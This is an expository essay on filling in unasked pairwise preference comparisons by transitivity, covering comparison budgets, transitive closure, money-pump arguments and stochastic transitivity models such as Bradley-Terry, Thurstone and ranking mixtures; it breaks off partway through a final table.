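# Filling in missing pairwise preferences by transitivity when few comparisons can be asked

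## Comparison tables, small budgets and the transitivity rule

In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two items and picks the better one. Education researchers use these comparisons to grade students' writing, economists use them to describe tastes, and people who test search engines use them to decide which of two documents answers a query better. Few projects can pay to compare every pair of items, so a common shortcut is to infer some answers from others. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C presumably also prefers A to C, so nobody needs to ask about A and C.

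A rater is a person who answers the comparison questions. The comparison table has one cell for every pair of items, and each cell records which item the rater prefers. The comparison budget is the total number of questions a researcher can ask the raters. An asked comparison is a cell filled with a rater's own answer, and an inferred comparison is a cell filled by reasoning from other answers.

### Why people compare instead of rating

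Asking for scores instead of comparisons takes far fewer questions. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) had crowd workers judge ten paintings in several ways. Rating the paintings took ten answers, while comparing every pair took 45.

Raters use scoring scales so differently that the same score from two people can mean different things. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, the average score ranged from 2.30 for the harshest rater to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. When raters compared items instead, they agreed somewhat better with the consensus ranking. The rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order, were between 0.777 and 0.923 for comparisons and between 0.714 and 0.870 for scores. Training helps only partly, since the scale can vary substantially even after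 careful instruction, according to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017).

One argument for collecting scores is that two scores show which item ranked higher, while a comparison doesn't reveal the scores, so scores seem to provide strictly more information. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of seven experiments, they gave 100 people a task, such as estimating how much of a box a circle fills or how far apart two cities are. They randomly assigned each person to either type in numbers or pick the larger of two. They then converted the typed numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes.

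The converted numbers did worse than direct comparisons in all seven tasks. For the circles, they were wrong 18% of the time, against 6% for direct comparisons; for the distances, 46% against 17%. The gap was small for advertising taglines, at 31% against 29%, though "error" there means disagreement between people because there is no right answer. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare items by first scoring each one in their heads. Comparing was also quicker, with the median person taking 98 seconds on the circles, against 181 for giving numbers. Part of that saving may come from the design, since the comparison version showed the same items two at a time and so may have required fewer answers. A later experiment in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that comparing was quicker and produced more agreement,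 but it had only eight raters and so adds little evidence.

Comparing also has drawbacks. One comparison yields a single bit of information and doesn't show how good either item is in absolute terms. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which is about evaluating computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a "poor" method that beats a "very poor" one by a wide margin but is still poor. A rater who must choose also has to combine all the ways the items differ into one answer. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* raises this problem for written arguments, for which earlier researchers had counted 15 separate qualities.

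### How fast the pairs multiply

The main drawback of comparing every pair is the number of questions. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n items, so eight items make 28 pairs, fifteen make 105, and fifty make 1,225. At ten seconds a question, one rater would need nearly three and a half hours to compare all fifty items. If the rater has to judge r criteria separately, the number of questions is multiplied by r, as *Crowdsourcing Pareto-Optimal Object Finding by Pairwise Comparisons* (2014) notes.

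People lose patience well before 1,225 comparisons. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, invite readers to compare nine holiday packages in all 36 pairs, and call the questionnaire long and exhausting. *To Rate or Not To Rate* recommends going back to ratings when there are more than three conditions to evaluate.

The other response is to ask about only some of the pairs. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, report that twentieth-century researchers often collected a decision on every pair, which limited them to small sets of items, and that many researchers have since stopped doing this. From 101 datasets they conclude that ten comparisons per item are generally enough to build a reliable scale, which means at most 500 questions for fifty items. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026),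 a survey of where academics would like to publish, required even less of each participant, since each venue had to appear in only three comparisons. With fifty venues and two venues per question, that would be 75 questions, leaving 1,150 cells empty.

Transitivity is a simpler way to deal with the empty cells than the usual method of fitting a statistical model to all the answers at once, which is discussed later. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2021) reports that earlier work had found transitivity in the relevance judgements of trained judges and had used it to cut the number of judgements dramatically.

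### Preference relations, ties and cycles

Osborne and Rubinstein describe a person's preferences as the answers she would give to a hypothetical questionnaire. It has one question for every pair of alternatives x and y, and three permitted answers: I prefer x to y, I prefer y to x, or I regard the two as equally desirable (a tie).

They write x ≽ y for "x is at least as desirable as y". A strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. A tie, x ~ y, means that both hold. A preference relation is then any such relation that meets two conditions:

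- Completeness: for all x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: for all x, y and z, if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Completeness rules out "I can't say" as an answer. Transitivity rules out certain combinations of answers, each of which would be fine alone.

The everyday version of the rule, with "prefers" in place of "at least as desirable", follows in a few steps. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z. Transitivity gives x ≽ z. If z ≽ x held as well, then z ≽ x and x ≽ y would together give z ≽ y, which contradicts y ≻ z. So z ≽ x fails, and x ≻ z. Similar reasoning covers ties: if x ties with y and y with z, then x ties with z, and if x ties with y and y beats z, then x beats z. (Whether the ties that real people report chain together like this is another matter.)

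A cycle is a set of answers such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking can satisfy all three, because the first two put A above C and the third puts C above A.

An incomplete comparison table doesn't necessarily mean an incomplete preference relation. A cell can be empty because nobody asked the rater about that pair, or because the rater has no preference to report, not even a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates gaps with exactly one resolution, which a person could reach by introspection or logical inference, from gaps with several possible resolutions or none. Filling cells by transitivity assumes that each gap has exactly one resolution.

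### The transitive closure

We can see everything that follows from a set of answers by drawing each item as a point and each answer as an arrow from the preferred item to the other. For example, five items make ten pairs, and four answers might be A over B, B over C, C over D, and C over E.

| Step | Comparisons | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | A→B, B→C, C→D, C→E | the rater's answers |
| First pass | A→C, B→D, B→E | two arrows in a row |
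| Second pass | A→D, A→E | three arrows in a row |

After the second pass, no new comparisons follow. The result is the transitive closure of the answers, which is the smallest transitive set of comparisons that contains them. The closure includes X over Y exactly when following the arrows from X can lead to Y.

Nine of the ten cells are now full. The tenth, D against E, stays empty because no walk leads from either to the other. The rater put both below C, so only a fifth question can settle their order.

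Suppose she had also answered D over A. Her answers would then form a cycle from A to B to C to D and back to A, so the closure would put A above B and also B above A. Transitivity cannot determine the order of pairs inside a cycle, so whoever keeps the table has to drop an answer or ask again.

### Eight items and seven questions

The running example has eight items, A to H, and therefore 28 cells. The true order is alphabetical, with A the best, and we assume for now that the rater always answers in line with it. The budget is seven questions.

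The seven comparisons can all be between neighbours: A against B, B against C, and so on to G against H. The resulting arrows form a single line from A to H, so transitivity gives the preference between any item and any later one. This fills all 28 cells, with seven asked and 21 inferred.

Six questions would not have been enough, because each pair of neighbours in the ranking needs its own question. No item lies between them, so no chain of other correct answers can link them. For any n items without ties, the minimum number of answers that can fill the table is n − 1. That is 14 answers for 105 cells (15 items), or 49 for 1,225 (50 items). In the best case, 2/n of the pairs must be asked, so the saving grows with the number of items.

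Now spend the seven questions on A, which meets each of the other items once and wins every time. Seven arrows leave A and none leaves any other item, so there is no second step to take. The table has seven full cells and 21 empty ones, and the rater's order among B to H is as obscure as before. H would do just as badly, by losing every time. An item from the middle does better, because everything that beats it must also beat everything that it beats:

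| Item that meets all the others | Items above it | Items below it | Inferred cells | Full cells, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 12 | 19 |

(E to H mirror D to A.) The number of inferred cells is the number of items above times the number below.

Asking in a line, rather than always about a single item, can still yield no inferred comparisons. Suppose the seven questions compare A and E, E and B, B and F, F and C, C and G, G and D, and D and H. They link all eight items in one line, just as the neighbour questions did. The answers are A over E, B over E, B over F, C over F, C over G, D over G and D over H. A, B, C and D win every comparison they appear in, and the other four items lose every one. Transitivity can't add to these seven answers because it needs an item that wins one comparison and loses another.

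Which preferences one can infer thus depends on which pairs one asked about and how the rater answered. Two raters who go through the same procedure can therefore end up with different pairs missing. Suppose the procedure takes three items in some order, asks about the first two, and compares the winner with the third. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) counts the orders of presentation that settle a given pair, a and c. All six do if the rater's favourite is a or c, but only the two that start with a and c do if the favourite is the remaining item. Pooling the comparisons over many raters therefore overrepresents those whose favourite is a or c, and the pooled share who prefer a to c will not, in general, match the true share.

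The eight-item example so far depends on a consistent rater and a lucky choice of pairs. Three questions remain open outside the example.

The transitivity rule may not hold for this rater and these items. When she compares only neighbours in the line from A to H, the cell for A and H is inferred from seven answers, none of which compares A with H. A rater who weighs different considerations in different pairs might well give the opposite answer if asked directly. She might also answer the same question differently tomorrow, and then one has to restate transitivity in terms of choice probabilities, meaning the chance that she picks the first item of a pair.

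If every cell in a table is asked, a wrong answer affects only that cell. In the line of neighbours, 15 of the 21 inferred cells depend on the answer about D and E, so an error there can affect all 15.

Seven questions can fill the table for eight items, but choosing them requires already knowing the order. Without that knowledge, no method can guarantee a full table in fewer than 16 questions. With a smaller budget, someone has to decide which cells may stay empty.

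## What an inferred preference claims, and whether rationality supports it

Suppose a rater puts A over B and B over C, and a researcher writes "A over C" in the empty cell. The researcher could mean any of three things:

- Prediction: the rater would pick A over C if someone asked her.
- Correction: the rater ought to prefer A to C, whatever she would in fact answer.
- Measurement: A has more than C of some quality that the items themselves have, such as length or the strength of an argument.

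*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gives an example in which a preference inferred by transitivity is the opposite of the person's actual preference. A department head offers a Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) and assistant professor at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B because the higher rank outweighs a small difference in pay, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. Transitivity then implies that he prefers A to C. But the $1,000 difference in pay between A and C is enough to outweigh rank, so Mr. S. prefers C.

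The inferred cell is wrong as a prediction of Mr. S.'s answer. It is right as a measurement of academic rank, since full professors outrank assistant professors, but wrong as a measurement of pay, as are the two answers it was inferred from. Whether it is right as a correction depends on whether Mr. S. is making a mistake at all and, if so, which of his three preferences is mistaken.

How to read an inferred preference depends on the project. A shop that wants to know what a customer will buy needs predictions, and an exam board grading essays needs measurements. Corrections matter most when someone has to act on the answers. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, developed a method for turning inconsistent answers into a ranking while working on treatment decisions for patients with cancer of the larynx, which require choosing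 one option.

### Five premises

Read as a prediction, the step from "A over B" and "B over C" to "A over C" needs five premises:

1. The rater has a preference on every pair, including the pair that nobody asks about.
2. Her preferences stay the same while the researcher collects and uses the answers.
3. Her preferences are transitive.
4. Her answers report her preferences.
5. She applies the same standard to every pair.

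Inferring a missing comparison can require much less of the rater when the comparisons measure a property such as length. If she correctly says that A is longer than B and that B is longer than C, then A is longer than C, whatever she thinks about A and C.

A rater can have a preference between two items without having thought about that pair. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if one were to compare them. He likens it to a pocket calculator, which stores no list of sums but has a procedure for working out any sum. On this view, the empty cell for A and C has a correct entry if the rater's procedure gives a definite result.

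Psychologists have long doubted that people's answers always reflect preferences they already hold. People often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, and sometimes they answer without having any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply these doubts to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. In a dataset of scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which one person scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because the answer seemed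 balanced the first time and evasive the second.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and constructed one on the spot in 14. Those figures don't show how common the problem is, because all 44 cases were already inconsistent and the classification is partly a matter of judgement. They also concern scores, which people use erratically even when their preferences are firm. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences where one reply is clearly better than another. They are worried about questions of value, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

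Transitivity can produce entries even where no preference exists. If a rater has no view about A, B or C and answers by tossing a coin, her answers about A and B and about B and C will form a chain half the time, and the researcher will fill in the comparison of A and C. That entry looks like any other inferred comparison, but it would match her own answer about A and C only half the time. Researchers also can't assume that such answers cancel out over many raters. In a second dataset, of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored the same material about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts.

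If preferences exist but change, an inferred cell may combine a preference from Monday with one from Friday and not match the rater's preferences on either day. Davidson and colleagues consider such change as an objection to transitivity, since someone might reasonably prefer x to y and y to z now, and z to x later. They answer that x now and x later are different alternatives, so no cycle exists. This answer defends transitivity but doesn't help someone filling in a table, because the first two preferences imply only that x now is preferred to z, and the researcher may need to know about x later.

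When transitivity itself fails, the prediction is wrong, as it was for Mr. S. Later sections take up the empirical question of how often raters are like him.

Answers can also misreport a preference. One person in the chatbot dataset gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the question, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the person read carelessly when giving the 47. Maas and colleagues allow for such errors by assuming that each pair has a fixed true choice, which the observed answer may misreport. An inferred preference is then correct only if every answer in its chain is correct, or if the errors happen not to change the result.

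The premise about a common standard is the hardest to check. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each rater may apply her own meaning consistently, so asking the same questions again would not reveal the difference. A single rater can also switch standards between pairs. If she prefers A to B for its tone and B to C for its accuracy, the inferred preference for A over C is not based on a single standard.

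Sometimes the switch is reasonable. Gustafsson discusses an example in which someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But if her only options are home and mountaineering, she goes mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Gustafsson would count staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice as different outcomes, so her preferences need not be cyclic. In a table with a single row for "home", however, transitivity would still fill in the wrong preference between home and mountaineering.

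### The money pump

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that Mr. S. is irrational. One is that his preferences leave him with no rational choice. They define a choice as rational if the person prefers no other alternative to the one chosen, and whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another.

The other reason is the money-pump argument. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces its first appearance to their paper. In the example, Mr. S. prefers job B to C, A to B, and C to A. He starts with C, and the department head offers him B, an associate professorship, for $25. Mr. S. pays, then pays another $25 to exchange B for A. The department head then offers to exchange A for C. A third $25 payment would leave Mr. S. with the job he started with and $75 less, and the department head could begin again.

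Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Mr. S. prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. If he prefers one thing to another, there is some sum, perhaps tiny, that he would pay to swap the worse for the better.
3. So there is a series of swaps, each of which he would accept, that returns him to his starting point with less money.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
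5. He pays because of the structure of his preferences, so those preferences are irrational.

Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics have disputed both the claim that a person with cyclic preferences is open to exploitation and the claim that this makes him irrational.

#### Foresight

The obvious reply is that Mr. S. should look ahead. Suppose he holds A and knows he will be offered three trades: A for C, then C for B, then B plus a small payment for A. He would accept the last trade because he prefers A to B by more than the payment. He can therefore foresee that accepting the second trade would leave him with A minus the payment, and he prefers C to that. So he takes C, refuses to trade again and loses nothing. Gustafsson accepts that this defeats the standard version of the argument.

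His repair is to ask for the money at the start. Mr. S. again holds A. The exploiter first offers to go away for a small payment. If Mr. S. refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and if he refuses that too, C for A. Mr. S. knows all this in advance and works backwards from the last offer:

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last: C for A | C | A | Accept, since he prefers C to A |
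| Middle: B for A | B | C, because he would accept the last offer | Accept, since he prefers B to C |
| First: pay to end the offers | A minus the payment | B, because he would accept the middle offer | Accept, since he prefers A to B by more than the payment |

So foresight leads him to pay, although refusing all three offers would have left him with A for free. The repair also avoids a problem with some other versions, which require Mr. S. to keep trusting his own rationality after choosing irrationally. Here, each choice that the reasoning supports ends the bargaining, so the argument doesn't depend on what he would do after a mistake.

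#### Refusing the trades

Mr. S. might refuse to pay for anything. Gustafsson answers that anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, and so would give up something, however small, to get X instead.

A more serious proposal is that Mr. S. should decide at the outset to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. He would then keep A and his money. But when the last offer comes, he holds A and prefers C, and only his earlier decision keeps him from trading. If he refuses, he acts against his own preference. If making the plan has changed his preferences, so that he now wants A more than C, then he has escaped by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument was meant to show he should do.

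He might instead care about keeping to plans, or about not being a victim, for its own sake. Gustafsson regards both concerns as irrational because they give weight to options that are no longer available. The argument assumes that only the options still open to a person should guide the choice, and someone who thinks a past commitment can itself be a reason will reject that assumption. Gustafsson's reply is strongest against a person who says that he prefers C, all things considered, and still turns it down.

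For Gustafsson's argument, it's enough that someone with cyclic preferences could meet such an exploiter, even though few ever will. He holds that whether someone is rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet.

#### Ties

Even if the money pump argument succeeds, it shows only that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. She might still regard A and C as equally good, or have no preference between them, and in either case the inference that she prefers A to C would be false. Mongin makes the general point that the classic argument deals only with cycles of strict preference, so it does not establish full transitivity.

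Gustafsson extends the money-pump argument to ties by turning them into cycles. Suppose the rater prefers A to B and B to C, but A ties with C. She prefers A to B by some margin, so she also prefers A minus a cent to B. If losing a cent is enough to break a tie, she prefers C to A minus a cent. Her preferences among A minus a cent, B and C then form a cycle, so the money pump applies.

The weak point of the money-pump argument is its assumption that someone indifferent between two options will prefer either one if a cent is added to it. Someone could be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson concedes that the assumption is a special case of transitivity. He argues that people who stay indifferent despite small payments are vulnerable to a different money pump, and he also gives a separate argument, using gambles,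 that doesn't need the assumption. Ruling out the remaining possibility, that the person has no preference between A and C, requires another money pump with its own premises. The claim that the person does not prefer C to A is therefore better supported than the claim that they prefer A to C.

### Long series of small trade-offs

Some philosophers think the values themselves are cyclic, so a person who judges them correctly will have cyclic preferences. Rachels (1998) argues that "all things considered better than" is not transitive, and Carlson quotes his main example in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*. Outcome A is one year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than in B, and so on until Z, which is 10⁵⁰ years of very mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, because multiplying the duration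 by 100 outweighs a slight drop in intensity. Yet Z seems better than A. Larry Temkin gives a similar series that starts with two years of torture and ends with a hangnail that hurts for thousands of years.

The conflict comes from three claims: a pain is always better than a slightly milder one that lasts much longer; pains range from extreme to very mild; and a very mild pain of any length is better than extreme pain for a significant time. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve object that these claims don't strictly contradict transitivity, because the drops in intensity might get smaller and smaller, so that the series never reaches a mild pain. They compare this with Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise. Carlson replies that it is no less plausible to assume equal drops, which lead from agony to mild discomfort in a finite number of steps. People can also distinguish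 only a limited number of levels of pain.

Voorhoeve (2008) gives a better reply in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"*. When two options are nearly alike in one respect and very different in another, people tend to disregard the first respect and decide on the second. Neighbouring outcomes in the series are nearly alike in intensity, so people decide on duration. Across the whole series, the small differences in intensity add up to the difference between agony and mild discomfort, which nobody disregards. Voorhoeve argues that this shortcut, together with psychological findings on how people evaluate painful episodes, explains the cyclic preferences and gives us reason to distrust them. This doesn't prove any particular judgement false, but it weakens a claim on which Rachels and Temkin's case depends, that the preferences are confident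 and entirely reasonable.

Suppose that Voorhoeve is right and "better than" is transitive. A researcher with these 26 outcomes might ask a rater only about the 25 neighbouring pairs and fill in the other 300 cells by transitivity. One of those cells would rank a year of agony above the mild pain. That cell could be wrong even though transitivity is true, because the rater's mental shortcut affects the neighbouring comparisons from which the cell is inferred.

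If Rachels and Temkin are right, the premise of a common standard is the problem. Some of the principles that Rachels lists as threats to transitivity say that the factors that matter for comparing A with C differ from those that matter for comparing A with B or B with C. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also treats choice as essentially comparative, and concludes that transitivity constrains rational preferences only in some cases. On such views, the items may have no overall order for the table to record.

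### From "should" to "would"

Even if the money-pump argument is sound, it concerns what a rational person may prefer, and Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do any harm. So the argument doesn't support the prediction that a rater will answer "A over C". If anything, it depends on the possibility that a person prefers C to A, since otherwise there would be no one to exploit. Davidson and colleagues likewise distinguish using their axioms as a standard of rationality from using them to describe and predict behaviour, which first requires settling what counts as evidence of a preference.

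The argument doesn't support the measurement reading either. If a rater ranked essays by neatness of handwriting, her preferences would be transitive and safe from every money pump, but her answers could be a poor guide to the quality of the writing.

The remaining possibility is that the inferred preference corrects the one Mr. S. holds, but rationality supports this only conditionally. Mr. S. can escape his cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences. The inferred preference is right if he reverses his preference for C over A, but wrong if he reverses either of the others, because he then still prefers C to A. A researcher who fills in "A over C" therefore favors the two preferences that Mr. S. happened to be asked about.

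Maas and colleagues ask about each pair an odd number of times, typically three or five. They keep the answers that never vary, and let a chain of more consistent answers overrule a less consistent one. If the unvarying answers form a cycle, the method stops, and they recommend reconsidering the data because imposing an order on it may be inappropriate. But when nobody has asked about A and C, the rater has given no answer to weigh against the chain. The researcher could show her the implied preference and ask whether she accepts it or would rather withdraw one of her earlier answers, but that uses the question the inference was supposed to save.

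## Transitivity when answers vary from one asking to the next

Mr. S. would presumably have given the same three answers on any day of the week, but many raters would not. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, asked 43 people, 23 of whom had damage to the frontal lobe, to choose between artworks, brands of chocolate bar and gambles. In each category, everyone saw all ten pairs from a set of five items 15 times. One person with frontal damage picked their overall favourite artwork over the runner-up nine times and the runner-up six times. (Yu and colleagues had chosen items of similar value, which makes such reversals more likely.)

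A researcher who had asked this person only once could easily have recorded either answer, so it helps to treat each answer as a sample from a choice probability. P(A over B) is the chance that the rater picks A when asked about A and B. If she has to pick one, P(B over A) is 1 − P(A over B). Each answer is then like one toss of a weighted coin, and it takes many answers to estimate the weighting well. If the true probability is 0.6, the share of A answers in 15 rounds will typically miss it by about 0.13.

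This treatment assumes that the probability of each answer stays the same and that one answer doesn't affect the next. A rater who remembers her earlier answer may repeat it, so experimenters often put unrelated questions between the repeats.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober discuss two explanations for varying answers. The rater may have a fixed preference and sometimes misreport it, as Maas and colleagues assumed, or her preference may itself vary. Regenwetter and colleagues find the error explanation reasonable for people who answer very consistently. But people often choose each of two items about half the time, and error could explain this only if error rates were close to 50%.

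Under either explanation, the transitivity rule does not apply directly, because it concerns fixed preferences. A researcher instead needs to know what P(A over B) and P(B over C) imply about P(A over C). In the example below, P(A over B) is 0.6 and P(B over C) is 0.8.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Stochastic transitivity comes in three common grades. Each applies to any three items for which P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 0.5:

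- Weak: P(A over C) ≥ 0.5.
- Moderate: P(A over C) ≥ the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C).
- Strong: P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

In the example, P(A over C) must be at least 0.5 under the weak condition, 0.6 under the moderate one and 0.8 under the strong one. Strong implies moderate and moderate implies weak, because the larger of the two probabilities is at least the smaller, which is at least 0.5. The reverse implications do not hold. If P(A over C) were 0.55, only the weak condition would hold, and if it were 0.7, only the strong one would fail.

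A researcher needs weak stochastic transitivity to fill in the direction of a cell, meaning which item the rater would pick more often. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that it holds exactly when every item can be given a number such that the rater picks the item with the higher number at least half the time. But the numbers show only the order. If P(A over C) were 0.51, the inferred comparison would have the right direction and still mispredict nearly half of the rater's answers.

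*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) defines the strong condition in an equivalent but more intuitive way. The items have an order, and if A is above B, A is at least as likely as B to be chosen over every other item. To recover the earlier formula, suppose the order is A, B, C. Since A is above B, P(A over C) ≥ P(B over C). Since B is above C, P(B over A) ≥ P(C over A), which is the same as P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B).

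### Bradley-Terry and Thurstone scores

Exact probabilities require a stronger assumption. Score models give each item a number u, and the choice probability depends only on the difference between two items' numbers:

P(A over B) = F(u_A − u_B)

Here F is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the difference is zero. The two classic models differ in the form of F.

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The odds of A over B, P(A over B) divided by P(B over A), are then e^(u_A − u_B). Adding the score differences between A and B and between B and C gives the difference between A and C, so the odds multiply. In the example, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for A over B and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B over C. The odds for A over C are therefore 6, and P(A over C) is 6/7, or about 0.857.

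The Thurstone model uses the standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ. It can be pictured as each item making an impression on the rater that varies around the item's score, with the rater picking whichever impresses her more at that moment. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to a score difference of 0.253, and 0.8 to 0.842. The difference between A and C is the sum, 1.095, which gives a probability of Φ(1.095), or about 0.863.

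Both models imply strong stochastic transitivity. If the scores fall from A to B to C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either the gap between A and B or the gap between B and C, and F never decreases as the gap grows.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison inferred from one answer about each pair is also as reliable a guide to the true order as a direct answer, provided the answers are independent and form a chain. The rater says "A over B" and "B over C" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the researcher infers A over C. She gives both opposite answers with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the researcher infers C over A. Her other possible answers don't form a chain, so the researcher infers nothing about A and C. When the answers do form a chain, the odds that the researcher infers A over C are 0.48 to 0.08, or 6 to 1, the same as the rater's odds of picking A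 over C if asked directly.

It is hard to tell from a few nearby items which F is right, since 0.857 and 0.863 are nearly the same. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell (2025), in *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons*, warn that a wrong choice can distort the scores considerably, so they estimate F from the data along with the scores. Across 11 datasets, the functions they found for animal dominance contests resembled one another but looked different from those for human sports and games. This is a reason to check how well either classic model fits before relying on an exact probability from it.

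### A rater who draws her ranking afresh

Regenwetter and colleagues tell the story of a student, Jim, who repeatedly lets his adviser choose between two of three meeting places. For each pair, she favors one place two thirds of the time: the alumni center (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni center. Her choices violate even weak stochastic transitivity, and Jim wonders whether she is rational.

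She turns out to choose whichever place is closer to where she has been teaching. On Mondays, her ranking is A, B, C; on Wednesdays, B, C, A; and on Fridays, C, A, B. Each day's ranking is transitive, but the totals across the three days form a cycle.

The general version of this is a mixture model. For each question, the rater draws a ranking of all the items from a fixed distribution and picks whichever of the two items ranks higher. P(A over B) is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B.

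Shah and colleagues give a mixture that produces exactly the 0.6 and 0.8 of the example:

| Ranking | Probability | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| B, C, A | 0.4 | no | yes | no |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | yes | no | no |
| Total probability of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

This rater never has an intransitive preference, but she picks C over A 60% of the time.

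No mixture with these two probabilities can push P(A over C) below 0.4. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. So a ranking with C above A must have B above A, or C above B, or both. Rankings of those two kinds have probabilities 1 − P(A over B) and 1 − P(B over C), and together they cannot exceed the sum. Hence

P(C over A) ≤ [1 − P(A over B)] + [1 − P(B over C)]

Since P(C over A) is 1 − P(A over C), rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

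P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If P(A over B) is 0.6 and P(B over C) is 0.8, this guarantees only that P(A over C) is at least 0.4. It could be as high as 1, for instance if the rater uses the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C with probability 0.4 each, and A, C, B with probability 0.2. So the researcher cannot fill in even the direction of the missing cell. The two known probabilities must add up to more than 1.5 to guarantee that the rater chooses A over C more often than not.

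Transitivity still works within a single day. If Jim asks his adviser on a Monday and she chooses A over B and B over C, he can correctly infer that she would choose A over C that Monday.

Choices can come from a mixture of rankings without satisfying weak stochastic transitivity, and can satisfy it without coming from a mixture. Another adviser in the story picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His choices easily satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them because the triangle inequality requires at least 80% for A over C.

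Moderate stochastic transitivity implies the triangle inequality. If P(A over C) is at least the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C), subtracting it from their sum leaves at most the larger one, which cannot exceed 1. According to Song and colleagues, a mixture of rankings exists for up to five items if the triangle inequality holds for every three items in every order. This condition is not enough for more items. Shah and colleagues construct a seven-item table that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and fits a score model with an unusual F, but that no mixture of rankings can produce. The Thurstone model is always a mixture of rankings if the rater's impressions of the items vary independently, because she can rank all the items by her impressions at the moment of asking.

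Yu and colleagues tested the mixture model separately for each of their 43 participants in each of the three categories. Their results table shows significant violations in only six of the 129 tests, though their text implies five. The test is demanding because only 5% of all possible sets of ten choice probabilities satisfy the triangle inequalities. But with five items, anyone who satisfies moderate or strong stochastic transitivity also passes it, so the results don't show whether a researcher could have inferred a missing preference for these people.

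*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper to *Transitivity of Preferences*, recommends abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of transitive preferences. The adviser shows why, since she fails the condition although each of her preferences is transitive. The condition is still relevant for filling in a comparison table, however, because an inferred "A over C" would mispredict about two thirds of her choices between A and C.

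### What can go in the missing cell

The table below gives the possible values of P(A over C) in the example under each assumption. The last column shows what each assumption implies for A against H, the two ends of the earlier line of eight items, if the rater picks the better item of each neighbouring pair with probability 0.6.

| Assumption | P(A over C) | What the researcher can fill in | P(A over H) |
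|---|---|---|---|
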